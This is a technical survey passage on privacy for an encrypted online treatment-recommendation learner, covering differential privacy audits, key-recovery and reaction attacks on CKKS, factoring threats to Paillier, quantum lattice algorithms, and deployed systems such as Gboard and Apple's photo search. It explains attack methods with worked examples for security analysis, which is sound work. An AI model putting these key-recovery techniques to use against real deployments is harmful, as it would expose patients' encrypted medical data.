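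A small ε can also be misleading if the guarantee is event-level and people have many records. *AdaPrivate-TS* (2026), a private learner for contextual bandits, has an event-level guarantee. With ε = 0.5 per visit, the highest possible TPR at an FPR of 1% is 1.6% for a patient with one visit, but 99.8% for a patient with twelve. Extra records also help real attackers, as the stronger results on groups of sequences show.

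Errors in generating the noise can break the differential privacy guarantee, whatever ε the operator claims. For example, if the tree mechanism draws new noise for a node in every total instead of reusing it, an observer can average some of the noise away. If a server restarts with the same random seed, it may add the same noise to two different totals, and an observer can then subtract one from the other to get the exact difference between the true totals.

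Rounding causes a subtler problem. Computers can't produce every real number, so their noise takes only certain values. Suppose, as an exaggeration, that the noise is always a multiple of 0.3. The app might then publish 5.3 if the true count is 5, but never if it is 6, because 5.3 is 0.7 below 6. Anyone who sees 5.3 and knows that the count is 5 or 6 can tell that it is 5. The real gaps are far smaller, but they can leak information in the same way. Programmers can avoid this by using whole-number noise for counts.

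Audits look for such errors by attacking the system. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) explains that because DP limits how well an attack can succeed, an attack's success gives a lower bound on the real ε. Suppose an auditor runs the noise program 10,000 times on each of two neighbouring data sets, and the attack answers "member" 500 times on one and 100 times on the other. The ratio of 5 implies an ε of about 1.6. If the operator claims ε = 1, the ratio should be at most 2.7, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) gives the formal rule that a mechanism violates its claim, at the audit's confidence level, if the lower bound exceeds the claimed ε.

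An audit that finds no violation proves much less than one that does, because a better attack might have succeeded. In tests on image classifiers, *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) raised the lower bound on ε by up to three times just by using a stronger membership attack. Audits can also miss errors that occur only in the running system. For instance, testing the noise program on its own would not reveal that the server reuses its random seed after a restart.

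## Attacks on the encryption and on the problems it rests on

An attacker who copies the app's encrypted records needs the secret key to read them. Without stealing the key, the attacker can try to solve the mathematical problem that hides it, or look for traces of it in the numbers that phones decrypt and pass on. That problem is ring learning with errors (Ring-LWE) for CKKS, the scheme HELBA uses, and factoring for Paillier encryption.

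### Equations with small errors

Take two unknown numbers and two equations:

3s₁ + 5s₂ = 31  and  4s₁ + s₂ = 13

School algebra gives s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 5. Learning with errors (LWE), which *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* (Smart, 2024) describes as noisy linear algebra, adds a small random error to each right-hand side, so the attacker might see 32 and 12. The attacker can try every plausible error when there are two unknowns, but thousands of unknowns give far too many combinations. School algebra also fails, because it multiplies and adds the errors until they hide the answer. LWE also keeps only the remainder of each result after division by a large number q, the modulus.

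Ring-LWE uses polynomials with N coefficients instead of single numbers. The attacker sees a random polynomial a and

b = a·s + e

where s is the secret key and e has small random coefficients. The rule X^N = −1 keeps products at N coefficients. Multiplying a polynomial by X therefore moves every coefficient up one place and brings the last one back to the front with its sign reversed. One such equation stands for N ordinary equations, all built from shifted copies of the same list of numbers. At HELBA's N of 65,536, the list has 65,536 numbers, while unrelated equations would need about 4.3 billion. This repetition makes the encryption much faster, but it is also a pattern that an attacker might exploit.

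A larger modulus q makes the problem easier to solve, because the errors are smaller relative to q. *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption* (Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues) lists the largest safe q for each N. For 128-bit security and the usual kind of key, the limit is 1,747 bits at N = 65,536 and 3,523 bits at N = 131,072. HELBA's 4,982-bit modulus exceeds both, which supports the earlier estimate that its experiment ran below the stated security level.

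### How a decrypted result exposes the key

To encrypt a message m, CKKS adds it to the right-hand side, so b = a·s + m + e. Decryption subtracts a·s and leaves m + e. Other schemes then round the error away, but CKKS keeps it and returns m + e as an approximation of m.

Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, showed that this leftover error can reveal the key. For an example with single numbers, let q = 1,000, s = 7 and a = 123, and let the message be 50 with an error of 2. Then b = 861 + 50 + 2 = 913, and decryption gives 913 − 861 = 52. Anyone who sees both the ciphertext (123, 913) and the result 52 can compute 913 − 52 = 861, which cancels the error. The key must then be 7, the only number below 1,000 that satisfies 123·s = 861 modulo 1,000. If the phone had rounded its result to 50, the attacker would have got 863, which still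 contains the unknown error.

With real polynomials the calculation is nearly the same. The attacker needs only one ciphertext and its decryption if q is a product of different primes, as it is in several libraries. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with anything. CKKS is still secure in the ordinary guessing game, because the attacker there never sees a decrypted result.

Li and Micciancio tried the attack on four CKKS libraries, with 32,768 numbers packed into each ciphertext. They had the libraries compute variances, logistic functions and exponentials, and ran each setting 100 times. In most settings they recovered the key every time, within a few seconds. The exceptions were mainly settings with very large numbers, where rounding in the decoding step made the result less precise. In theory, a slower attack could work there too, but it needs calculations too large for existing software.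 One of the four libraries was PALISADE 1.10.4, the release that Garcelon and colleagues used for HELBA.

The attack threatens anyone who shares a key with strangers. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* describes several data owners who encrypt under one public key and receive a model computed from all their data. One of them might work out the secret key from the decrypted model and then read everyone else's records. The treatment app would face the same danger if a third party kept the secret key and sent patients only the raw decrypted recommendations.

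Switching to a scheme with exact arithmetic removes this leak, but not all similar leaks. According to Bossuat and colleagues, researchers have since attacked exact schemes too, by exploiting computations that occasionally decrypt to the wrong answer. Designers of exact schemes therefore have to choose settings that make wrong answers extremely rare.

### Noise that protects the key

Li, Micciancio and colleagues (2022), in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, repaired CKKS by adding Gaussian noise to every decrypted result before anyone else sees it. They borrowed the method for choosing its size from differential privacy, but the two neighbouring inputs are now the exact answer and the CKKS answer, instead of two sets of patients. If these differ by at most t and the noise has standard deviation σ, then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how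 well an observer can tell the two cases apart, is at most

t² / (2σ²)

The noise therefore has to be enormous compared with t, the largest error that the computation could produce. For one reasonable security target, the rule is

σ = t · 2³² · √(24·n·N)

where n is the number of results that phones will ever release under one key. At HELBA's N, σ is about 2⁴⁶ times t for 130 releases and about 2⁵² times t for a million. Each result loses that many bits of precision on top of its ordinary error. A library that works with 64 bits would have only about 12 left for the ordinary error and the answer together. Li and colleagues note that PALISADE and another library, Lattigo, can compute with up to 128 bits. Higher precision needs a larger modulus, though, and a larger modulus needs a larger N.

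They also proved that the number of bits of noise must grow in proportion to the security level, so a better analysis could save at most a constant factor.

This noise does not protect the patients whose data went into the result. It is large compared with the rounding error but small compared with the answer, so an observer still learns the answer. If a recommendation reveals the tenth patient's outcome, adding the noise does not hide it.

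PALISADE's developers had tried to use less noise by measuring the actual error in each result and fitting the noise to it. Li and colleagues broke this version with the formula x₁² − x₂, which equals 0 for the inputs 0 and 0 and also for 100 and 10,000. Larger inputs produce larger errors, so the library added more noise for the second pair. In one setting, the released values were about 125 times as large on average for the second pair as for the first, and anyone who saw them could tell which pair had been used.

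Even noise based on the worst case can be too small if the operator changes the computation. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) cites 2024 work that got around the repair by choosing the noise for one computation and then running another. The paper's own demonstrations use CKKS without the repair, and it claims no security for them if decryptions are shared. It advises anyone who shares decryptions to set the noise for the exact computation and the number of releases.

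### Whether online learning shares decrypted results

In HELBA, the list of treatments that a phone decrypts stays on the phone, and the choice of A or B reveals almost nothing about the rounding error. The update check, however, meets the condition for the attack because the phone sends a decrypted number back to the operator.

It is less clear how much the operator could do with these replies. Li and Micciancio's attack used all 32,768 numbers in a decrypted ciphertext, while the operator of HELBA needs only one number back. If phones send only that number, the attack doesn't work in its current form. This is weak protection, because CKKS without added noise fails the stronger guessing game, so no proof shows that sending the replies is safe.

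The repair is also harder to apply to an online learner than to a one-off calculation, because the operator's next request depends on the answers so far. Li and Micciancio constructed a scheme that is safe when the attacker fixes all requests in advance, but whose key the attacker can recover with two requests if the second can depend on the first answer. The 2022 repair covers requests that depend on earlier answers, but only up to the planned number of releases. After that, the app has to change keys and move its encrypted V and u to the new one. HELBA's matrix inversion also takes more steps as the number of patients grows, so a designer would have to set the noise for the longest calculation the app will ever run.

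Other learners avoid sharing decrypted results. In Suh and Tanaka's value iteration, for example, the client returns only encrypted values to the server. If contexts come from a fixed distribution, a learner can also plan its few batches in advance, as Sarmasarkar's does, so it needs no update check. Running that learner under encryption would still require rewriting its other steps as additions and multiplications.

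### Learning the key from yes-or-no replies

A dishonest operator needs even less information from the phones. *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (Bian, Choe and colleagues, 2026) considers software that checks whether a decrypted result lies in a plausible range and asks for a new one if it doesn't. The operator sees only whether the client accepted the result.

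Each coefficient of a typical CKKS key is −1, 0 or 1. The server builds a ciphertext that decrypts to a plausible value only if a guess about one coefficient is right. It first tests whether each of the N coefficients is zero, using one request each, and then uses one more request per non-zero coefficient to find its sign. About two thirds of the coefficients are non-zero, so the total is about 109,000 requests at N = 65,536. Bian and colleagues recovered the full key in every test. Keys with only 128 non-zero coefficients, which some systems use for speed, took about 1,800 requests.

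The attack works only if the server has certain public keys for rearranging packed values, which many CKKS systems provide. It also requires an operator who actively cheats, while HELBA assumes one who is honest but curious. But all patients in HELBA's basic version share one key, so an operator could send one fake recommendation to each of 109,000 patients and watch which phones ask again. Each patient would see at most one odd result. The usual fix isn't designed for this attack, because even the stronger guessing game doesn't allow made-up ciphertexts.

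### Factoring and Paillier

A Paillier public key contains a number that is the product of two secret primes. Multiplying 43 by 47 to get 2,021 is easier than finding 43 and 47 from 2,021, and for numbers with hundreds of digits, finding the primes becomes impractical. Paillier's security proof uses a related assumption, but anyone who can factor the public number can decrypt every message encrypted with that key.

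In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's AI model Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number with 270 digits. The public record for factoring RSA numbers had been 829 bits from 2020 until that month. According to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, an article on PostQuantum.com, Weis thinks many organisations with large GPU fleets could now factor 1024-bit RSA numbers.

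Ciucanu and colleagues used 1024-bit keys for their encrypted linear learner. Its main server isn't given the secret key, but with enough hardware it could probably now compute the key and read the rewards. Their earlier protocol used 2048-bit keys, which are still far beyond the factoring record. A secure version of the linear learner would need longer keys today, so it would run slower than the published running time.

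Longer keys give factoring-based encryption little lasting protection against a large quantum computer, because Shor's algorithm, known since the 1990s, can factor large numbers efficiently on such a machine.

### The quantum algorithm of November 2026

Lattice schemes such as CKKS were supposed to survive quantum computers. Ring-LWE and LWE belong to this family because an attacker can restate them as a search for a certain point in a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an AI-found quantum algorithm for lattices with the repeating pattern of Ring-LWE. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, gives its running time as roughly

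n^(poly(k)·log n)

Here n is the degree of the polynomials, which this text otherwise writes as N, and k is the rank, roughly the number of polynomials that a lattice is built from. For a fixed rank, the time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows far more slowly than exponentially. Ignoring constants, n^(log₂ n) rises from 2⁶⁴ at degree 256 to 2²⁵⁶ at degree 65,536, while 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. The time grows much faster with the rank. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an update in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that the time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank.

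In the original post, *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Aaronson had written that Ring-LWE can no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although the constants make the attack impractical. CIRG agrees that it is impractical. Against the smallest versions of the US encryption and signature standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, much worse than earlier attacks. The standards keep the degree at 256 and gain security by raising the rank, which limits how much the speed-up can grow. On 3 December, NIST said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

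Homomorphic encryption instead keeps the rank as low as possible, since a CKKS key is a single polynomial. Designers raise the degree to get both depth and security, and the new algorithm gains on older ones as the degree rises at low rank. CIRG's assessment doesn't discuss homomorphic encryption, so applying it to HELBA is an inference.

The algorithm as published probably doesn't threaten CKKS either. If the exponent grows exactly with the square of log n, it is four times as large at degree 65,536 as at degree 256. To beat the 2¹²⁸ operations that CKKS settings are chosen to require, the algorithm would therefore have to take fewer than 2³² operations on a similar problem of degree 256. CIRG's figure for that degree is above 2¹⁰⁰⁰, though at a higher rank and with a much smaller modulus. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) notes that the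 modulus, the size of the errors and the rank all strongly affect such an attack, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to CKKS.

In 2024, Yilei Chen proposed a quantum algorithm for LWE. Before an error was found in it, Smart checked which schemes it would affect. Its conditions held for BGV, a homomorphic scheme with a modulus of around 1,000 bits, but not for the forerunners of the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. CIRG expects improvements to the 2026 algorithm soon, and these could likewise affect the homomorphic scheme CKKS before they affect the standards.

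Current security tables don't allow for any of this. Bossuat and colleagues treat Ring-LWE as ordinary LWE because nobody knew how to exploit the ring's structure. They also removed earlier quantum estimates because the quantum methods known at the time gave only a small improvement.

Attacks that run on ordinary computers have also improved slightly. CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve. These attacks take only slightly less than exponential time, and CIRG doesn't estimate how long they would take at real key sizes.

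For ordinary encryption, CIRG suggests combining schemes that rest on different problems, so that an attacker has to break both. This works for sending a message but is hard to apply to an encrypted learner, because the operator of the treatment app can't add up numbers through a second, unrelated layer of encryption. CIRG also considers lattices without the repeating pattern safer after Anthropic's results, but using them would mean giving up the compact equations that make CKKS usable.

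### Ciphertexts that someone keeps

An attacker can copy a ciphertext in 2026 and decrypt it later if a better computer or algorithm becomes available. Ryan gives this risk as the reason why replacing encryption methods is more urgent than replacing digital signatures. A forged signature is useful only while people still accept the old scheme.

Medical data can stay sensitive for decades. If the treatment app records that a 25-year-old has HIV, that fact will still matter in 2056. The operator can switch to stronger keys, but any ciphertexts an intruder has already copied remain under the old key. The operator may also have kept every ciphertext. HELBA needs only the encrypted V and u to continue learning, but patients can't check whether the operator deletes their individual messages.

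A differentially private release doesn't weaken in this way. An observer with a quantum computer in 2056 faces the same limit on what they can learn about the patient as one today, as long as the app has released nothing more about that patient. In practice, this protection depends on nobody being able to reconstruct the noise, which programs usually draw from a pseudorandom generator. An attacker who later recovers the generator's seed could subtract the noise and get the exact numbers.

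However, the differential privacy guarantee covers only what the learner released. An intruder who copies the raw records from a central DP server can read them immediately. A stolen copy of local DP reports will reveal no more in thirty years than it does now.

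## Systems that combine encryption with noise

Combining encryption with noise could give the treatment app the accuracy of central DP without a trusted operator. For both guarantees to hold, noise must be added to a result before the result reaches anyone the guarantees are meant to protect against, and none of those people may know exactly how much noise was added.

The operator therefore must not draw the noise. The patients' phones can each contribute a little, or the data owner can add it after decrypting a result. Several servers can also draw it jointly so that none of them knows the amount, or sealed hardware can add it where the operator can't see it.

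### A bandit split between several parties

In *Privacy-Preserving Multi-Party Contextual Bandits*, Hannun, Knott and colleagues (2019) built a contextual bandit using secure multi-party computation (MPC) rather than HE. In MPC, several parties compute a result together without seeing one another's inputs. For example, a clinic might have patients' test results and an insurer their prescription records. Both would help the learner choose a treatment, but neither organisation is allowed to show its data to the other. A pharmacy hands out the treatment, and a follow-up service records whether the patient recovers.

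The clinic and the insurer each hold a random-looking share of every number. To share the number 5, the clinic draws a random number below 1,000, say 732, sends it to the insurer and keeps 273. The shares add up to 1,005, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 1,000. Neither share alone reveals anything about the original number.

To add two shared numbers, each party adds its own shares. To multiply x by y, the parties need a secret triple of random numbers, a, b and c = ab, that someone has shared between them in advance. They reveal x − a and y − b, which look random, and then compute

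xy = c + (x − a)·b + (y − b)·a + (x − a)(y − b)

With x = 6, y = 7, a = 2 and b = 10, this gives 20 + 40 − 6 − 12 = 42. A trusted third party, secure hardware or a simple form of HE has to prepare the triples.

The parties can run a whole linear learner this way. They compute reciprocals by repeated multiplication, as HELBA does, but they can compare two scores exactly by converting the shares into bits, which avoids HELBA's long chains of polynomials. At the end they send their shares of the chosen action to the pharmacy, which adds them up. The clinic and the insurer never learn which treatment the patient got, and only the follow-up service sees the reward.

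The pharmacy could still infer something about the patient from the treatment. Hannun and colleagues protect against this with the learner's own exploration. With probability γ, the learner replaces all scores by random numbers, and since the coin flip that decides this is also secret-shared, nobody knows whether a given choice was random. With K treatments, the one with the highest score has probability 1 − γ + γ/K and each of the others has γ/K. The privacy loss from one revealed action is therefore

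ε = log(K/γ − K + 1) ≤ log(K/γ)

With 10 treatments and γ = 0.1, the top treatment has probability 0.91 and each other treatment 0.01. The privacy loss is about 4.5, or 4.6 by the simpler bound. If the pharmacy starts out 50% sure of a fact that decides between two treatments, it can end up 99% sure.

The theorem covers only one revealed action. Privacy losses add up over later choices, so the bound reaches 46 after ten actions. To keep the total at ε = 1 over 1,000 actions by simple addition, γ would have to be about 0.9999, which means choosing almost entirely at random. A fixed γ also makes regret grow linearly. At γ = 0.1, 9% of patients get something other than the treatment with the highest score, however much the learner knows. The follow-up service also sees each reward without noise, and the theorem doesn't limit what the service can infer from those rewards.

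Hannun and colleagues tested the learner on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. For each image, the learner picked one of the 10 digits and found out only whether it was right. It earned the same reward as an ordinary learner with the same exploration rate, but with two parties it ran nearly 500 times slower. Both parties ran on one machine, and a real network would add delays because the parties exchange messages for every multiplication. Finding the highest score was the slowest operation, taking about 34,000 times as long as it ordinarily would with 100 actions.

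They also tried a membership inference attack. The attacker feeds a person's record to a saved copy of the model and sees the action and the reward. It guesses "member" if that reward, for that action, was more common in the training data than in fresh data. The attacker's advantage (true positive rate minus false positive rate) was 1–2% early in training, soon fell below 0.75%, and rose slightly towards the end.

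This is a good result, but the DP guarantee explains little of it, since at ε = 4.5 it would allow an advantage of up to 98% from a single action. The low figure may come mostly from the model, which had about 200 weights for 60,000 images and so had little capacity to memorise any of them. The attack was also weak because it ignored the sequence of past actions and rewards. Hannun and colleagues expect that using the sequence could make it stronger.

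The protocol assumes honest-but-curious parties that don't collude. If the clinic and the insurer pooled their shares, they could read everything. Timing can also leak the action. If patients on drug A report back after two days and patients on drug B after two weeks, the clinic can guess the drug from when the shared reward arrives. Hannun and colleagues suggest adding random delays.

### Sphinx: encrypted biases and noisy weights

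In Sphinx, from Tian and colleagues, one client owns all the data and the secret key, and one server does most of the computing. This setup would suit a hospital that rents a cloud server better than an app with a million separate patients. The learner is a neural network trained on the correct answer for every example, so it is not a bandit.

Each layer of the network multiplies its input a by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of numbers b called the biases, and applies a simple non-linear function:

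output = f(Wa + b)

Sphinx encrypts the biases and leaves the weights readable but noisy. Training on one batch of examples works as follows:

1. The client encrypts the batch and sends it to the server.
2. The server computes Wa + b for each layer under encryption. The client decrypts each result, applies f and encrypts the output again.
3. The server works backwards through the layers to compute the gradients, which indicate how to change W and b to reduce the error. The gradients are still encrypted.
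4. The server updates the encrypted biases itself and sends the gradients for W to the client.
5. The client decrypts them, scales down any that are too large, averages them, adds Gaussian noise and returns the result unencrypted.
6. The server updates W.

The client draws the noise, so the server can't subtract it. The scaling in step 5 limits how much one example can change the average, and this limit determines how much noise the client needs.

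Noise also makes the encrypted computation faster. With N = 8,192, multiplying two ciphertexts took 0.9 milliseconds, plus 6.8 milliseconds to shrink the result back to normal size, while multiplying a ciphertext by a readable number took 0.3 milliseconds. Because W is readable, Sphinx avoids most of the slower multiplications and can use smaller ciphertexts.

Sphinx trained about 35 times faster than a version that encrypts the whole model. On MNIST, a batch of 500 images took 390 seconds. At that rate, one pass through the 60,000 training images takes 13 hours and generates about 1.1 terabytes of traffic.

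The trained network can classify a new image in 0.05 seconds, compared with 49 minutes for the fully encrypted version, but this comparison used a single image and the fully encrypted version can process many at once. Sphinx also needs about 6 seconds of preparation per image, and the client and server have to repeat any unused preparation whenever the model changes. A learner that updates after every patient would lose much of the benefit of preparing in advance.

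| Images | ε | Best accuracy with Sphinx | Best accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.5 | 92% | 98.5% |
| MNIST digits | 1 | 94% | 98.5% |
| MNIST digits | 2 | 96% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 2 | 54% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 4 | 58% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 12 | 72% | 78.8% |

These figures use δ = 10⁻⁵ and are close to what the same training achieves when the operator is trusted with the data. The harder task loses much more accuracy.

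The operator still sees the structure of the network and the noisy weights after every update. At ε = 2, an attack that uses this information can correctly flag at most 7.4% of the training examples at a false positive rate of 1%. Tian and colleagues tried to reconstruct training images from the noisy gradients. When the bias gradients were visible, they could recognise objects in some of the images. Hiding the biases, as Sphinx does, made reconstruction much harder with the same noise.

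Sphinx's DP guarantee covers only what the server sees. The biases contain no noise, so anyone who receives the decrypted model gets exact numbers computed from the training data. If the hospital published the model, the stated ε would not apply. Sphinx also meets the condition for Li and Micciancio's attack on CKKS, because the client returns values it has decrypted. The noise makes that attack harder, but Tian and colleagues chose the amount of noise to hide the images, and their privacy analysis doesn't cover the secret key.

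### Noise that patients add together

In the treatment app, no single patient owns all the data, so none can act as the client does in Sphinx. *Distributed Differential Privacy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Zhou, 2022) describes a method in which all the phones create the noise together. It uses secure aggregation, a form of MPC that shows the operator only the sum of many phones' messages. In a simple version, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its message and the other subtracts. These numbers make each message look random, but they cancel in the sum.

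Their learner gives each remaining treatment to a batch of new patients, with batches of 2, 4, 8 and so on. After each round of batches it drops any treatment that is clearly worse than another. Take a batch of 1,024 patients and ε = 1. Each phone does the following:

1. It converts the reward into a whole number from 0 to 32, because secure aggregation works only with whole numbers.
2. It draws two random numbers from a Pólya distribution (a distribution over whole numbers) and adds their difference to the reward.
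3. It sends the result through secure aggregation.

The 1,024 differences add up exactly to discrete Laplace noise, the whole-number version of the noise a trusted operator would add. The sum therefore satisfies pure DP before the operator sees it. Each phone's contribution fits into 16 bits, although secure aggregation requires extra messages.

The regret is of the same order as with a trusted operator, Σ log(T)/Δ + K·log(T)/ε. Local DP multiplies the non-private regret, Σ log(T)/Δ, by 1/ε². With two drugs that help 70% and 50% of patients and ε = 0.1, the regret is about 25·ln T with shared noise and 500·ln T under local DP, ignoring constants. Skellam noise, the difference between two Poisson counts, reduces the privacy term to order K·√log(T)/ε but gives a slightly weaker privacy guarantee.

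In the example, more than 99% of the phones add no noise, and the few others add fairly large noise values. If secure aggregation failed, the operator could read almost every patient's exact outcome. If the phones used local DP instead, each report would still protect its sender.

The total noise also shrinks if phones disconnect after the learner has fixed the batch size, or if some patients tell the operator how much noise they added. Chowdhury and Zhou assume that secure aggregation works perfectly and that each patient contributes once, though they separately analyze the case where patients return. They tested the learner only in simulations, where its regret per round matched that of a trusted-operator learner on long runs and was slightly higher on short ones.

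Zhou (2023), in *On Differentially Private Federated Linear Contextual Bandits*, considers several hospitals that each treat their own patients and regularly combine their statistics. In an earlier learner of this kind, the hospitals exchanged noisy data whenever one of them had gathered enough new information, but they used exact data to decide when to exchange.

Suppose two hospitals have each treated one patient and an exchange takes place. Hospital 2 knows that its own patient did not trigger the exchange, so Alice, the patient at hospital 1, must have. Hospital 2 therefore learns that Alice's feature vector is unusually long, which could mean that she has both diabetes and heart disease. HELBA's update check leaks information in the same way.

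Zhou's learner uses a fixed schedule instead. With M hospitals and T patients at each, the hospitals exchange data every √(T/M) patients. For 16 hospitals with 10,000 patients each, that means every 25 patients, or 400 exchanges. If each hospital adds enough noise on its own to protect its patients, the privacy term in the regret is M^(1/4) times as large as with a single trusted operator, or twice as large for 16 hospitals. A shuffler between the hospitals and the server removes this factor because the hospitals can then share the noise.

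### Google's keyboard models

Google trains the language models in its phone keyboard, Gboard, on what people type. The models suggest the next word and correct mistakes. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), the first one with a formal DP guarantee was a Spanish model that went into use in February 2022.

Google states its guarantees as zero-concentrated DP (zCDP), a variant whose parameter ρ makes it easier to add up losses over many rounds. For any δ, a guarantee of ρ implies

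ε ≤ ρ + 2·√(ρ·ln(1/δ))

The Spanish model had ρ = 0.81, which gives ε of at most 9.4 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty later models. In each training round, at least 6,500 phones compute changes to the model from their own text and send only those changes. The server sums the changes and adds noise with the tree mechanism. The privacy guarantee covers everything one phone contributes to a model, which is much stronger than event-level privacy. The new models were good enough to replace the old ones. In German, for instance, people accepted the suggested next word 8.3% more often than with the older, simpler model.

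For two of the models, in US English and Spanish, Xu and colleagues also used secure aggregation, so the server never saw any individual phone's changes. But the server received the exact total before adding the noise, so users had to trust Google to add it, which Chowdhury and Zhou's method does not require. Training with secure aggregation was also noticeably slower.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Gboard's newest training system, which solves this problem with trusted execution environments. These are parts of a processor that keep their memory secret even from the machine's owner and can prove to outsiders which program they are running. Phones now encrypt their training data and upload it with a policy listing the programs allowed to process it. A key server, which also runs in trusted hardware, gives the decryption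 key only to those programs. Google publishes the programs in a public log, so anyone can check that they add the noise.

The system also prevents a restart error that can cancel out noise. Suppose the program publishes a noisy model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206. A new copy can continue from a state saved after round 200 or later, but not from an earlier one. Otherwise it could publish a second version of an old model with fresh noise, and an observer could average the two.

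For an English model, the guarantee improved from ρ = 0.641 to 0.215, or from an ε of at most 8.3 to 4.7 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Part of the gain comes from spreading each phone's contributions evenly, which the program can do because it has all the uploads before it starts. In one comparison over 5,000 rounds, a phone took part at most 3 times, compared with 8 in the old system. Google tested the new model with 3.5 million phones in each group and found no significant change in typing speed or in how often people corrected words. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

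The guarantee now depends on the hardware rather than on a hard mathematical problem. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known security weaknesses. The operator can also see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, but not their contents.

### Apple's encrypted photo search

Apple runs HE at a much larger scale than any of the learners in this section, in its Enhanced Visual Search feature, which recognises landmarks in photos. According to Apple, the phone turns the part of a photo that may show a landmark into a list of numbers, encrypts the list and sends it to a server. The server compares the encrypted list with its database without decrypting it, and the phone decrypts the resulting scores. The CKKS attack doesn't apply because Apple uses BFV, a scheme with exact arithmetic, and the decrypted results stay on the phone.

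HE alone was too slow because the server had to compare every query with the entire database. Rishi and Mughees (2025), in *Apple's Deployment of Homomorphic Encryption at Scale*, give figures for a test database of 3.2 million entries, searched with 10,000 processor cores. An earlier system that used only HE answered 909 queries per second and sent 17.4 megabytes per query. Apple's system answers more than 25,000 queries per second, using 0.4 seconds of core time for each, and sends 0.56 megabytes per query.

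Most of the speed-up comes from dividing the database into clusters of similar images, so that the server searches only the cluster the phone requests. The choice of cluster is not encrypted and could reveal roughly what the photo shows, so Apple hides it with fake queries. Phones send these alongside the real ones, at random times and through a relay, run by another company, that removes the sender's address. The server sees only how many queries each cluster received, and the fake ones add noise to these counts. *Wally* (2024), which describes the method, gives a DP guarantee for the server's view of the counts. This protection depends on the relay not cooperating with Apple.

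Apple's web page gives ε = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for each user's photo library, while Rishi and Mughees give the same ε with δ = 10⁻⁹. This ε is the smallest among the deployed systems described here, but the task is easier to protect because the system only has to hide which clusters a phone asks for, and the server does not learn anything from the photos.

In other features, Apple does learn from people's photos. Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* describes how the company uses DP to learn which scenes people often photograph at popular places. Since iOS 17, the Photos app has used the results to choose cover pictures for places and collections.

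### Which deployed systems learn online

None of these deployed systems is a bandit that chooses an action for a user, receives the reward and adjusts its next choice. The older keyboard training comes closest, because it uses an online learning algorithm and each round's model determines what the next phones compute. But Google released a model to users only after training, so the model's suggestions did not affect its training data.

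| System | Privacy guarantee | Does it learn online? |
|---|---|---|
| Gboard, Spanish model (2022) | ρ = 0.81 (ε ≤ 9.4) | Only during training |
| Gboard, seven models that rank candidate words (2023) | ε from 5.1 to 9.6 | Only during training |
| Gboard, English model trained in trusted hardware (2026) | ρ = 0.215 (ε ≤ 4.7) | No: it collects all data before training |
| Apple Enhanced Visual Search (2025) | ε = 0.8 | No: it searches an existing database |

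The ε values for Gboard use δ = 10⁻¹⁰. At ε = 5 or more, DP alone does not rule out a highly accurate membership attack, so the older keyboard models' practical privacy depends partly on how hard such an attack is to carry out. Each guarantee covers the training of only one model, so the privacy losses add up if the same phone helps to train several.
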